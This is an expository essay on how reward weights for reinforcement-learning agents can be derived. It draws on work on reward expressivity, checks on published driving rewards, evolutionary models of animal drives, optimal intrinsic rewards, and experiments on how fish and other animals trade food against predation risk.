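Sometimes it is easier to say which policies are acceptable than what each outcome is worth. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives procedures that turn such a statement into a reward function. The designer must fully describe the environment by giving a finite list of states and actions, the probability of every move between states, the discount factor and the starting state. The designer must also describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of paths of a fixed length. A ranking need not compare every pair of options. The procedure returns a reward function that fits the task, or reports that none exists.

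Given a set of acceptable policies, the procedure calculates how often each one would visit each state, with later visits discounted. It does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. A policy's score is the sum of the states' rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy visits that state. All the acceptable policies must have the same score, and each of their neighbours must score lower by some margin. These requirements are linear in the unknown rewards, so a standard method called linear programming can find the rewards that make the margin as large as possible. If the largest possible margin is zero, no reward function meets the requirements. The procedure doesn't have to check every other policy, because in these environments a policy that can't be improved by changing a single action is the best.

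If the rewards can be any numbers, the time this takes grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, which computer scientists count as efficient. Abel and colleagues show that the problem becomes NP-hard if the designer has to pick the rewards from a fixed, finite list, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist for that case.

The same reasoning can produce weights. For example, the requirement that the pavement outscore the cobbles is a linear inequality in the robot's three weights. With the weights on speed and battery set to 1, it gave a parcel weight above 10. More comparisons like this narrow the range of possible weights further. But three weights are less flexible than a separate reward for every state, so there may be no weights that satisfy all the comparisons, even when separate rewards would.

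For some tasks, no choice of rewards works. Suppose the robot crosses the river once in the morning and once in the evening, and the company wants it to use each bridge once, in either order, to spread the wear. Let the rewards for the north and south bridges be n₁ and s₁ in the morning, and n₂ and s₂ in the evening. Leaving discounting aside, the two acceptable policies score n₁ + s₂ and s₁ + n₂, and the two unacceptable ones score n₁ + n₂ and s₁ + s₂. The two scores in each pair add up to the same total. If the acceptable policies tie for the best score, neither unacceptable policy can score higher, so both must match it to reach that total. Abel and colleagues give an example with this structure, and also show that no reward can single out the policies that always move in the same direction on a grid.

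In both cases the reward can depend only on the current state and action. If the robot's state in the evening included the bridge it took that morning, the company could reward it for taking the other bridge. A reward with several entries also helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that some such reward can always pick out a given set of policies that don't randomise, although it gives no algorithm for checking its conditions. Other impossible cases hardly matter. Bowling and colleagues discuss one from the same work in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so no reward can give them different scores.

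Abel and colleagues tested how common impossible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every environment, some sets had no matching reward function, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

For most real tasks, the input is hard to supply. Even an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has more than a million policies that don't randomise, and the designer must already know which are acceptable. A company that could list the good policies for its robot could usually program one of them directly. The procedure is more useful when the designer understands the environment better than the agent does and can only communicate with the agent through rewards. It can also show that no reward will work, which trial and error could never establish.

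### Checks on paper

The easiest kind of calculation tests weights that somebody has already chosen. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to published rewards for self-driving cars. Failing any of the first four checks indicates a flaw in the reward, and failing any of the other four is a warning sign.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for published rewards |
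|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward favours a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 clearly contained shaping |
| Order of preference | The scores rank two drives the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The scores favour driving at a crash rate people would reject | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | A trained agent repeats bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant cases |
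| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to make agents perform better | 8 of 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits the full reward, discount factor, length of a step or conditions for ending a run | 9 of 10 |

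The check on risk tolerance finds the crash rate at which a reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked. In Knox and colleagues' illustration, a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores −5 and a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores −10. If a car completes a fraction p of its trips and crashes on the rest, driving and parking score the same when

−5 = 10p − 10(1 − p)

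This gives p = 0.25, or one successful trip for every three crashes. If a full trip is 1 km, then for each crash the car drives a third of a kilometre on successful trips and half a kilometre on the trip that ends in the crash, a total of 0.83 km. An agent with this reward should therefore drive even if it crashes every 0.83 km.

Before this check, seven of the nine rewards already scored a crash above staying parked. One of the other two, for crossing road junctions, gave 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, so a car that waits out the 20-second limit scores −1. If we ignore the small penalty for time spent driving, setting off scores better than waiting as long as the car makes at least four and a half safe crossings per collision. Setting aside the reward from a racing game, none of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk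 16- or 17-year-old, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of how often such drivers crash.

Simply comparing the weights in a reward can show how much each term matters. Knox and colleagues list the terms of a reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator. It gave 1 for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 times the collision damage, which was measured from 0 to 1. The penalty for the worst possible damage therefore cancels the reward for only 0.02 millimetres of progress. This penalty has practically no effect, although a crash also ends the run, so the car loses whatever reward it would have earned on the rest of the route.

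A designer can also use this equation to set a weight. Suppose the public would accept one crash per million kilometres. With the scores for success and parking from the illustration, a crash would have to score about −15 million. The designer needs to know what risk is acceptable, but doesn't have to train a car to find the weight.

One objection is that a car losing 15 million points per crash might learn never to move, because it drives badly at first. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true size as the car improves. They treat the small penalty as temporary shaping, so the true objective stays the same.

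A more serious limitation is that the checks are done by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, but considered it impractical to verify by hand that a reward never encourages bad behaviour in something as complex as traffic. It calls for automatic validation, which could begin with programs that generate dangerous traffic situations. A designer who compares a crash with a parked car will catch a reward that ranks those two outcomes wrongly, but will miss errors in the many pairs that nobody has thought to compare.

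### The need for a correct model and a stated objective

Most of these calculations depend on a correct model of the environment. If the delivery company wrongly believes that its parcel count responds equally to speed and care, it calculates a weight of 1 instead of the correct 0.6, and its net gain falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but none that works in both. They can search efficiently for a reward function that suits every environment on a list, but the designer has to be able to write the list.

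Potential-based shaping is an exception, because the potentials cancel in any environment. A poor model of the environment leads only to poorly chosen potentials and slower learning. But the designer must already have a true reward for shaping to add to, and the other calculations also need some statement of what the designer wants.

Both requirements are easy to meet in chess and Go. The rules are a perfect model, and, as Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning*, a player who only wants to win can write the reward down exactly.

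In driving, even the simple objective of reaching the destination is hard to state. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a car for the proportion of the route it covers. A car that always stops halfway would then score the same on average as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others, but the researchers would rather use a taxi service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them off halfway. A better measure would depend on what the passenger can do where the car stops. Stopping short is worse for someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine than for someone going there for a snack.

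## Why the best weights depend on the agent as well as the task

A company may struggle to say exactly what it wants from a robot, but the true objective of natural selection is simply fitness, an animal's expected reproductive success. Animals want food, warmth, sex and safety for their own sake, not as ways to have the most offspring. Each of these drives is a proxy objective for fitness, and its strength is its weight.

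In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why evolution did not produce an animal that wants only offspring and eats because it understands that eating helps it have them. They argue that drives make up for gaps in the animal's understanding. If they are right, calculating the best weights requires knowing the mistakes of the agent that will use them, as well as having a correct model of the environment and a clear objective.

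### Drives as corrections for mistaken beliefs

An animal that understood the world perfectly would do best with offspring as its only aim, but it would have to know a great deal. For example, a human would have to know that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, and how that figure varies with the partner's age and health. Random mutations can easily make a taste for carrots a little stronger or weaker, and selection then keeps the strength that works best. It is much harder for mutations to build in the facts about vitamin A. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that a summary of what people know about nutrition would run to thousands of pages.

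In their model, an animal finds food and must decide whether to eat it. Eating may be risky, for instance because a rival guards the food. The animal survives to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't, so the true advantage of eating is Δ = p − q. The animal can't observe p and q directly, so it estimates them from what it sees and hears. The believed advantage, δ, is its estimate of p minus its estimate of q.

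Surviving to reproduce is worth 1 to the animal, and the act of eating is worth y, which is the strength of the drive. The animal eats if

y + δ > 0

When y is zero, the agent eats whenever it believes that eating improves its chances. When y is 0.2, it also eats when it believes that eating lowers its chances by less than 20 percentage points.

The best y satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The E stands for an average, and the vertical bar restricts that average to certain cases. So the equation requires that the true advantage averages zero across all the cases in which the believed advantage is exactly −y. In those cases y + δ is zero, so the animal is undecided. If eating would help on average in these cases, a slightly stronger drive would tip the animal into eating, and it would survive more often. If eating would do harm on average, a slightly weaker drive would be better. (The model assumes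 that the average true advantage never falls as the believed advantage rises.)

Samuelson and Swinkels' first example uses a straight line:

E[Δ | δ = t] = a + bt

Here t is any value of the believed advantage, a is the average true advantage when the animal thinks eating makes no difference, and b is how much the average true advantage rises for each unit of believed advantage. Replacing t with −y gives a − by = 0, so y = a/b.

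If, for example, a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the best y is 0.2.

| Believed advantage of eating | Average true advantage | Without a drive | With a drive of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | Eats | Eats |
| −0.1 | 0.05 | Refuses | Eats |
| −0.2 | 0 | Refuses | Undecided |
| −0.3 | −0.05 | Refuses | Refuses |

If b is 0.25 instead, the animal's beliefs are a poorer guide to the truth, and the best y rises to 0.4. A believed disadvantage of 0.3 now goes with a true advantage of 0.025 on average, so the animal should eat. As b approaches zero, the drive should outweigh almost any belief. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't go long without blinking, since they rarely have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

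The weight is therefore a poor measure of how much an action is worth. An animal whose beliefs were correct on average would have a = 0 and b = 1, so the best y would be 0 no matter how much eating helped it. Likewise, an animal needs no separate drive for courtship if it wants sex and knows that courtship leads to it.

The best weight depends on the animal's error when it is nearly undecided, not on its average error. Suppose a is 0.1, b is 0.5 and the believed advantage averages 0.6. The true advantage then averages 0.4, so the animal overrates eating by 0.2 on average. The best y is still 0.2, which encourages eating, rather than the −0.2 that would offset this average. The animal already eats, correctly, in most of the cases where it overrates eating. A small change in y affects only the cases in which it is nearly undecided, and there it underrates eating.

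Another of their examples lets us calculate how much a drive helps. The value of p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the animal perceives it exactly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. In this case a is 1/6 and b is 1/2, so the best y is 1/3. These assumptions determine the animal's chances of surviving to reproduce.

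| Animal's knowledge of q | Strength of the drive | Chance of surviving to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Random estimate | 0 | 50.0% |
| Random estimate | 1/3 | 52.5% |
| Random estimate | 1 | 50.0% |
| Correct | 0 | 55.6% |
| Correct | 1/3 | 50.0% |

The best drive recovers a little under half of what the animal loses through ignorance. A drive three times as strong makes the animal eat every time, which is no better than having no drive. If the animal learns the true value of q but keeps its old drive (last row), it eats every time, because p + 1/3 is always above 1/3, and it does worse than it did when it was ignorant.

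Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution could not make drives unnecessary by improving the animal's beliefs instead, because a different way of turning signs into estimates could remove the need for a drive at one value of q, but not at all the values that an animal meets. This assumes that the animal uses the same rule to interpret every sign. If it could use the correct rule for each, it would need no drives. They concede that a single rule is unrealistic, but argue that any real animal's rules are coarse compared with the variety of situations it faces.

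The best weight on the same action can vary between situations because an animal makes different mistakes in each. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a steak that a person would have to hunt for with one that is already in front of them. In a numerical version, refusing gives a survival chance of 1/2 in both situations, but the person's estimate of this chance is random. The chance from accepting, which the person perceives exactly, averages 9/16 in both situations. It ranges from 1/8 to 1 for the hunt, but only from 3/8 to 3/4 for the steak at hand. The best weight y is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the steak at hand, even though accepting is worth the same on average. The hunt's weight is smaller because a hunt can be so dangerous that the person needs to be free to refuse it, whereas refusing the steak at hand never gains them much.

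How useful an inborn fear is can depend on which errors experience fails to correct. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite and is otherwise uneventful, and a poisonous mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is twice as deadly, but survivors learn to avoid it. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no warning, and has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 crossings. An inborn fear is therefore more useful for snakes than for mushrooms. Many people do fear snakes and few fear mushrooms, but this pattern was already known, and nobody measured the errors that the model relies on.

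### Inherited knowledge and local knowledge

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary draft by Rayo and Robson (2012), also explains drives by what animals don't know. But the animal they describe draws correct conclusions from the information it has, and just lacks the information that selection has accumulated over many generations, such as the fact that fatty food is a vital source of energy. The animal also has local information that selection could not have supplied, such as where the food is today.

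Rayo and Robson propose that inherited information shapes what an animal wants, and that the animal then uses its local information to get it. They consider two other ways of combining the information unrealistic for humans. Animals could aim for offspring alone if they were born knowing everything that selection had accumulated, and they would not need to think at all if selection had fixed the right response to every possible observation.

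Their simplest example fits a squirrel that is storing food for the winter. Let x be the amount it stores and σ the amount it will need, both in days' worth of food. Its fitness is −(x − σ)², so storing too much is as bad as storing too little. Past winters suggest that it needs an amount s, with an error of variance v_s. The squirrel's own reading of the autumn suggests an amount t, with an error of variance v_t. The squirrel makes the best choice if it maximises the expected value of

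fitness − w(x − s)², where w = v_t/v_s

The second term is a drive to store the traditional amount, and w is its weight. Suppose the estimate from past winters is 100 days, and the squirrel's own estimate is 140 days, with three times the variance. Then w is 3 and the squirrel stores 110 days' worth. Someone with both estimates would choose the same amount, since they would give the past three times as much weight as the squirrel's estimate. If the two were equally reliable, w would be 1 and the squirrel would store 120 days' worth.

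Rayo and Robson prove that a drive of this kind can produce the best choice in a much wider range of problems, under assumptions that include diminishing returns to each action. The drive is added to fitness as a separate term and depends on the action and the inherited information. The weight again reflects the quality of the agent's information. In the squirrel's case, w is the same however harmful a bad winter is, because multiplying fitness and the drive by the same number doesn't change the squirrel's choice.

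Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hiker on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers are more dangerous in total than polar bears, because the hiker meets many more of them, but bears are more frightening. Rayo and Robson suggest that there is rarely a good reason to approach a bear, so an inherited fear can safely override the hiker's judgement. But there are often good reasons to cross a river, and only the hiker can see the conditions that determine whether it is safe.

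### A scale that moves with circumstances

An agent may also be unable to detect the difference between two rewards. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) treat happiness as a measuring instrument for comparing actions. In a 2005 draft of the article, they assume that happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and that a person can't tell two actions apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small.

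Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and a fruit-gatherer can't detect differences smaller than 0.05. If the scale covers harvests from 0 to 100 kilograms, each kilogram adds 0.01, so the gatherer can't choose between two trees whose expected harvests differ by less than 5 kilograms. If every tree within reach yields between 40 and 50 kilograms, a scale that covers only that range adds 0.1 per kilogram, so the gatherer can detect a difference of half a kilogram.

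The best scale in the draft is even more concentrated, with happiness jumping from its minimum to its maximum at a single reference point. If the person can perceive very small differences, this point is close to the average harvest from the best action. The harvest also depends on luck, so a slightly better action makes the person slightly more likely to land above the jump. If feeling very happy or unhappy is physically taxing, the jump becomes a smooth curve that is steepest near the same point.

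The reference point has to move when conditions change. If good and bad conditions tend to last, last year's harvest helps predict this year's, so people should compare their harvest with their own past harvests. If neighbours share the same weather, comparing harvests with theirs removes its effect. Rayo and Becker derive both comparisons from the same model.

An agent with limited precision is an exception to the rule that only the ratios between weights matter. It chooses better when its rewards differ most among the options it faces, so the size of the weights matters too.

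### The optimal reward problem

The designer of an artificial agent can choose its reward in the way that selection shapes an animal's drives. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the best reward as

r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

R is the set of reward functions the designer is willing to consider. The history h is everything that happens when a particular agent learns from reward r in an environment drawn from a given collection. F is the true objective, which scores the whole history, and E is the average over histories. Finding r* is the optimal reward problem. If R contains a reward that matches the true objective, r* does at least as well as that reward, and sometimes better.

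Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated world of 36 squares, divided into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners changed from one run to the next. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and after a drink it became thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. Its true score was the number of steps on which it was not hungry, so water added nothing to the score directly.

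The agent's main limit was time, since it had a lifetime of 75,000 steps and learned by updating Q-values, its estimates of future reward. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 if it wasn't thirsty and −0.05 if it was, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Only penalties in a narrow range did better than the best reward that ignored thirst. When the penalty was too large, agents drank so much that they didn't eat enough.

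*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a similar experiment with two boxes in place of the food and water. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food for the first 10,000. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one rewarded eating but also gave a hungry agent a slightly higher reward when it had just opened a box. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes. When the food arrived, it already knew how to get from one box to the other, while an agent rewarded only for eating still had to learn this. Under some other reward functions, agents kept the boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

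The zero point of the reward scale mattered too. Among rewards that depended only on eating, the best ones gave a hungry agent a small penalty instead of zero. Subtracting the same amount from the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best, but it made the agent explore more. Its value estimates started near zero, so after a few penalties the actions it had tried looked worse than the ones it hadn't.

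### Agents that cannot see or plan far enough

The largest gains came from agents with more severe limits than a short life. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent searched for a worm at the ends of three dead-end corridors. Each time the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could see the worm only when they were on the same square, and it couldn't remember which corridors it had checked. It planned with a model that predicted food wherever it had found food before.

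The task reward was 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise. The alternatives added a weighted bonus for taking an action that the agent had not taken recently in the same place. Before weighting, the bonus was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action there. Over 10,000 steps, the agent with the task reward got stuck and ate 1.1 worms on average, while an agent that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to the bonus, and the agent that learned from it ate 408.7.

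The agent's bonus for not repeating itself has nearly seven times the weight of eating, even though someone who wants worms eaten wouldn't care whether the agent repeats itself. The weight is that high because the bonus keeps the agent searching when it would otherwise stay put based on its model of the world. Potential-based shaping couldn't have kept it searching, since shaping leaves the best policy unchanged and its influence fades as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues note that Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar argument about animals.

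Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, repeated the search for hidden worms over longer runs and added two environments. One had a dark room in which the agent couldn't tell two squares apart. With the task reward, it kept going in and out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The other had a fan that blew the agent away from the worm. The agent's model assumed that its movements didn't depend on where the worm was, so it tried to push through the wind. In both new environments, the researchers searched for the best weights on eating, on entering places where the agent's predictions had been wrong, and on trying actions it had rarely taken.

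| Environment | Random moves | Task reward | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

Scores are the number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps. For the hidden worm, the comparison agent kept track of where the worm could be. For the other two, it was the best of the agents that went around the difficult squares. The agents with the best rewards also went around them, because the reward penalised them for going where their predictions failed.

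The gains are so large partly because the task reward and the agent were so badly matched. For the hidden worm, giving the agent a memory worked better than any reward the researchers found. Changing the reward is more useful when it isn't practical to fix the agent, for example because a better model would take too much computing power.

The clearest evidence that the best weights depend on the agent comes from an experiment in which Sorg and colleagues kept the task the same and varied how far ahead the agent could plan, from 0 to 9 steps. This time the agent could see the worm. At 0 steps, it moved at random whatever its reward was. At 8 steps or more, it could plan all the way to the worm from anywhere, so no other reward could improve on the task reward. In between, the bonus for new actions helped a lot. In some cases, an agent with the best reward did at least as well as one that had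 the task reward and could plan two steps further.

However, the best weights don't change with every limit on the agent. Sorg and colleagues also used Acrobot, a standard test in which an agent has to swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line. They varied how finely the agent distinguished the arm's positions and speeds. The usual reward is −1 for each step until the agent succeeds. At every level of detail, the best reward they found was about −0.1 per step plus the height of the tip. It improved performance at all levels except the coarsest, where the agent's estimates were too crude to make use of the height.

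### Whether a designer can know the agent's errors in advance

If a designer knew exactly how an agent would go wrong, they could calculate a reward to correct it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, prove this for an agent that plans with an incorrect model of its environment. The designer first decides what score each action should have in each situation. The reward for an action is then

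desired score − γ × (best desired score in the next situation, as the agent's model predicts it)

where γ is the discount factor. If the model gives several possible next situations, the designer averages over them. When the agent plans, it adds the second term back, so each action ends up with the score the designer wanted.

For example, suppose a delivery robot must choose between the north road, which leads to the customer, and the south road, which leads back to the depot, but its map swaps the two destinations. The designer wants the north road to score 10 and the south road 5. The best desired score is 20 at the customer's street and 2 at the depot, and γ is 0.9. Because the robot expects the north road to lead to the depot, that road's reward should be 10 − 0.9 × 2 = 8.2. The south road's reward should be 5 − 0.9 × 20 = −13. Using its faulty map, the robot adds 1.8 to the north road's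 reward and 18 to the south road's, gets 10 and 5, and goes north.

With a correct map, the same formula gives rewards of −8 for north and 3.2 for south. If the designer gave those rewards to the robot with the faulty map, it would calculate scores of −6.2 and 21.2 and go south. So a reward that is right for one robot can be wrong for another with the same task.

This proves that a suitable reward exists, but it isn't a practical way to find one. The designer has to set a separate reward for every action in every situation. They also have to know beforehand what the robot should do, as with Abel and colleagues' procedure.

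The same paper shows which part of the problem a designer can solve by calculation. To improve a weight, the designer needs to know how a small change in it affects the true score. That effect is how much the weight changes the agent's behaviour multiplied by how much the behaviour changes the score. The designer can calculate the first factor because the planning program that turns rewards into actions is known. Sorg and colleagues estimate the second from experience while the agent is running. A designer with an accurate simulator could estimate it in simulation instead, but that would be calibration.

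Designers can also know some of an agent's limits from its specification, such as how many steps ahead it plans and what its sensors can't detect. Sorg and colleagues could tell from the layout of the corridors that no agent that planned 8 steps ahead would need a different reward. In the dark room and fan experiments, they correctly expected positive weights on eating and on rare actions, and a negative weight on failed predictions. But they had no "sharp intuitions" about the precise values, and found them by running agents with many different weights.

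Precise weights may not always be necessary. When Sorg and colleagues swapped the weights between the dark room and the environment with the fan, the agents did almost as well as before. A rounded set of weights also worked in both. But the two original sets were nearly the same, so this is better evidence that weights can carry over between environments than that an agent can tolerate large errors in them. In the experiment with food and water, only a narrow range of thirst penalties helped.

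A designer could also measure an agent's errors before choosing a weight. To decide how strongly to encourage its robot to take short cuts, the delivery company could have the robot estimate how much each of a few hundred short cuts would raise the chance of a successful delivery. It could then send test carts along both the short cut and the usual route, and plot the true advantage against the robot's estimate. If the best-fitting line has intercept a and slope b, the best weight is a/b, relative to a value of 1 for a successful delivery. This would still count as derivation, because no robot would have learned from the weight. The company should do most of its tests on short cuts where the robot would be nearly undecided, because a line that fits well on average may fit badly there.

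This works if the robot's errors stay the same, but a learning robot's errors change with experience, and the weight affects what it experiences. A robot with a stronger drive to take short cuts will try more of them and learn more about them, which changes a and b. In the experiment with the boxes, the extra reward served only to make the agent practise opening boxes, so that it knew more when the food arrived. To calculate such a weight, the designer would have to predict how the agent learns as well as measure its current errors.

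Natural selection can produce drives of the best strength without predicting that strength or measuring a or b. In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, the chance of survival rises steadily up to the best strength of a drive and falls after it. Animals with slightly better drives leave more offspring, so small mutations are enough to reach the best strength. But this process is trial and error, and it takes many generations.

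Weights that correct an agent's errors also go out of date when the agent improves. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the true objective. In Samuelson and Swinkels' example, the animal that learned the true value of q but kept its drive survived less often than before, which suggests that the old reward could even do harm. A designer who gives an agent a better model or more time to plan should reduce the corrective weights and leave the value weights alone, so they need a record of which weights are which.

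## How animals weigh their needs, and what a changed environment does to them

Natural selection set the strength of animals' drives by trial and error, but biologists can try to calculate what those strengths should be. Since the 1980s, behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects survival and reproduction, have worked out how much danger an animal should accept for a given amount of food, then tested whether real animals accept that much. These experiments come close to testing whether someone could derive an animal's weights from a description of its surroundings.

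### The price of food in danger

Food is measured in calories and danger in the chance of dying, so comparing them requires a common unit. McNamara and Houston argued in *The common currency for behavioral decisions* (1986, quoted by the philosopher Spurrett) that any evolutionary explanation of behaviour has to find such a unit. That unit is fitness, which *Modelling and interpreting fish bioenergetics* simplifies to the resources an animal can put into reproduction multiplied by its chance of surviving until it reproduces.

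Suppose a young fish can expect 100 offspring over its life, and one more gram of growth would raise that to 104. Each extra percentage point of risk of death lowers the expected number by about one, so the fish should accept up to about 4 points of risk for the gram. If it could expect 400 offspring and a gram still added 4, each point of risk would lower the number by about 4, so it should accept only about 1 point.

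Ludwig and Rowe (1990), in *Life-History Strategies for Energy Gain and Predator Avoidance Under Time Constraints*, derive the general formula. Let f be the number of offspring an animal can expect, given its mass m and the date. In a habitat where it grows at rate g and dies at rate μ, its prospects improve at the rate

g × ∂f/∂m − μ × f

and it should choose the habitat where this is highest. The term ∂f/∂m is the number of offspring that one more gram would add. The formula is a weighted sum of two proxy objectives, growth and safety. The weight on growth is the worth of a gram, and the weight on safety is everything the animal stands to lose by dying. Both weights depend on what the animal will do for the rest of its life, so a biologist generally has to solve the whole problem to find them, as with a shadow price.

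Gilliam (1982), in *Habitat Use and Competitive Bottlenecks in Size-structured Fish Populations*, found a simple rule for animals too young to breed. It applies in a population of constant size, where conditions stay the same and breeding continues all year, so the best choice of habitat doesn't depend on the date. The animal must pass through every size on its way to adulthood, and it does best by minimizing its risk of dying at each one. Its risk of dying while it gains one gram is about μ/g, its mortality rate divided by its growth rate, so it should choose the habitat where that ratio is lowest.

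For example, a fish might feed among weeds or in open water.

| Feeding site | Growth (grams per week) | Death rate (per week) | Deaths per gram | Chance of surviving 10 grams of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeds | 1 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Open water, few predators | 3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 85% |
| Open water, many predators | 3 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 72% |

When predators are few, the fish should feed in open water. A week there is two and a half times as dangerous as a week in the weeds, but the fish needs only a third of the time to grow. When predators are many, it should stay in the weeds. A fish that only avoided danger or only maximised growth would get one of these cases wrong.

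The short cut fails when its assumptions are false. Gilliam shows that an adult should accept less danger for the same growth than a juvenile, because the adult also risks the offspring it is producing now. Ludwig and Rowe drop the assumption of constant conditions and give the animal a deadline. Suppose the pond dries up on a fixed date, when the animal will lay 20 eggs for every gram of its mass above 5 grams. In the last few days, moving from the weeds to open water with many predators adds 2 grams of growth a week, enough for 40 more eggs. It also adds 0.08 to the weekly death rate, which reduces the number of eggs the animal can expect by 8% a week. The gain and the loss are equal when the animal can expect 500 eggs, which corresponds to a mass of 30 grams. Smaller animals should therefore feed in the open and larger ones should stay in the weeds, even though the weeds have fewer deaths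 per gram of growth at every size.

An animal can sometimes do best by switching habitats during the season. Ludwig and Rowe find that if the slow habitat has fewer deaths per gram, small animals should start there and move to the fast one later, when their size partly protects them from predators. If the fast habitat has fewer deaths per gram, they should start there and hide in the slow one once they are large. In both schedules, the best ratio between the weights on growth and safety generally shifts as the animal grows and the deadline approaches, even though the formula for it stays the same.

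### Predictions tested on live animals

Gilliam's thesis describes young bluegill sunfish in Michigan lakes that feed among weeds until they are three or four years old, although they would usually grow faster in open water. In an experiment by Gilliam and his colleagues, small bluegills moved towards the weeds when predators were present, but larger ones, which the predators couldn't eat, did not. This result fits the theory, but it would also fit any rule that made small fish cautious.

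Gilliam and Fraser (1987) tested a numerical prediction about how fish weigh food against danger in *Habitat selection under predation hazard*. They gave young creek chubs (a kind of minnow) a refuge and two feeding sites, with worms in the sediment and adult chubs as predators. A fish that needs a certain amount of food and can hide the rest of the time should feed where its risk of death per unit of food is lowest. In separate trials, they measured how fast the predators killed young fish and how fast the young fish ate. They then calculated how much food the more dangerous site would need before the fish should switch to it. The fish's later choices agreed well with the prediction.

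Gotceitas, in *Foraging and predator avoidance*, repeated the test with young bluegills and patches of artificial weed with 100, 250 or 500 stems per square metre. With no predator, the fish chose the patch where they could eat fastest. With a largemouth bass present, they chose the patch with the fewest deaths per unit of food. Fifteen minutes after exposure to a bass, their choices fell between the two rules. The theory doesn't predict this intermediate stage from the true danger, which was by then zero. It might predict it from the danger the fish perceived, but nobody had measured that.

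Researchers in both experiments worked out the choices in advance, so derivation succeeded, though in a small setting. The fish chose between two sites, and as with the delivery robot's two routes, a range of exchange rates leads to the same choice. The researchers also had to measure death rates before they could calculate anything, and predators ate some of the fish in the process.

In *A determination of the energetic equivalence of the risk of predation*, Abrahams and Dill (1989) used guppies' choices to find out how much extra food would make up for the danger of a predator, rather than predicting those choices. Suppose ten guppies share two feeders that each supply 100 pieces of food. With no predator, they split evenly and get 20 pieces each. If a predator near one feeder leaves four fish there and six at the other, the four get 25 pieces each and the six get about 17. The difference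 of about 8 pieces is the extra food that makes up for the danger. To restore an even split, the experimenter would have to raise the supply at the dangerous feeder to about 142, so that each of the five fish there got about 8 pieces more than each fish at the safe one.

This calculation assumes that the danger to each fish stays the same as more fish arrive. Moody, Houston and McNamara (1996) objected in *Ideal free distributions under predation risk* that a predator that can catch only one fish at a time threatens each fish less when the group is larger. The extra food needed to make up for the danger then depends on how many fish are present, and the fifth fish would come back for less food than the calculation gives. Even a perfect measurement would show only how much extra food the guppies accept in return for the danger. To find out whether accepting that amount maximises their fitness,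 a biologist would still need a calculation like Gilliam's.

Other animals also behave as if they weigh danger against food. Lima and Dill (1990), in *Behavioral decisions made under the risk of predation*, review many cases, including an experiment in which ant colonies chose between two sugar solutions, and a larger, predatory ant was beside the richer one. When the safe solution was nearly as strong, the ants preferred it and worked faster to make up the difference. When it was much too weak for faster work to make up the difference, they chose the richer solution despite the predator.

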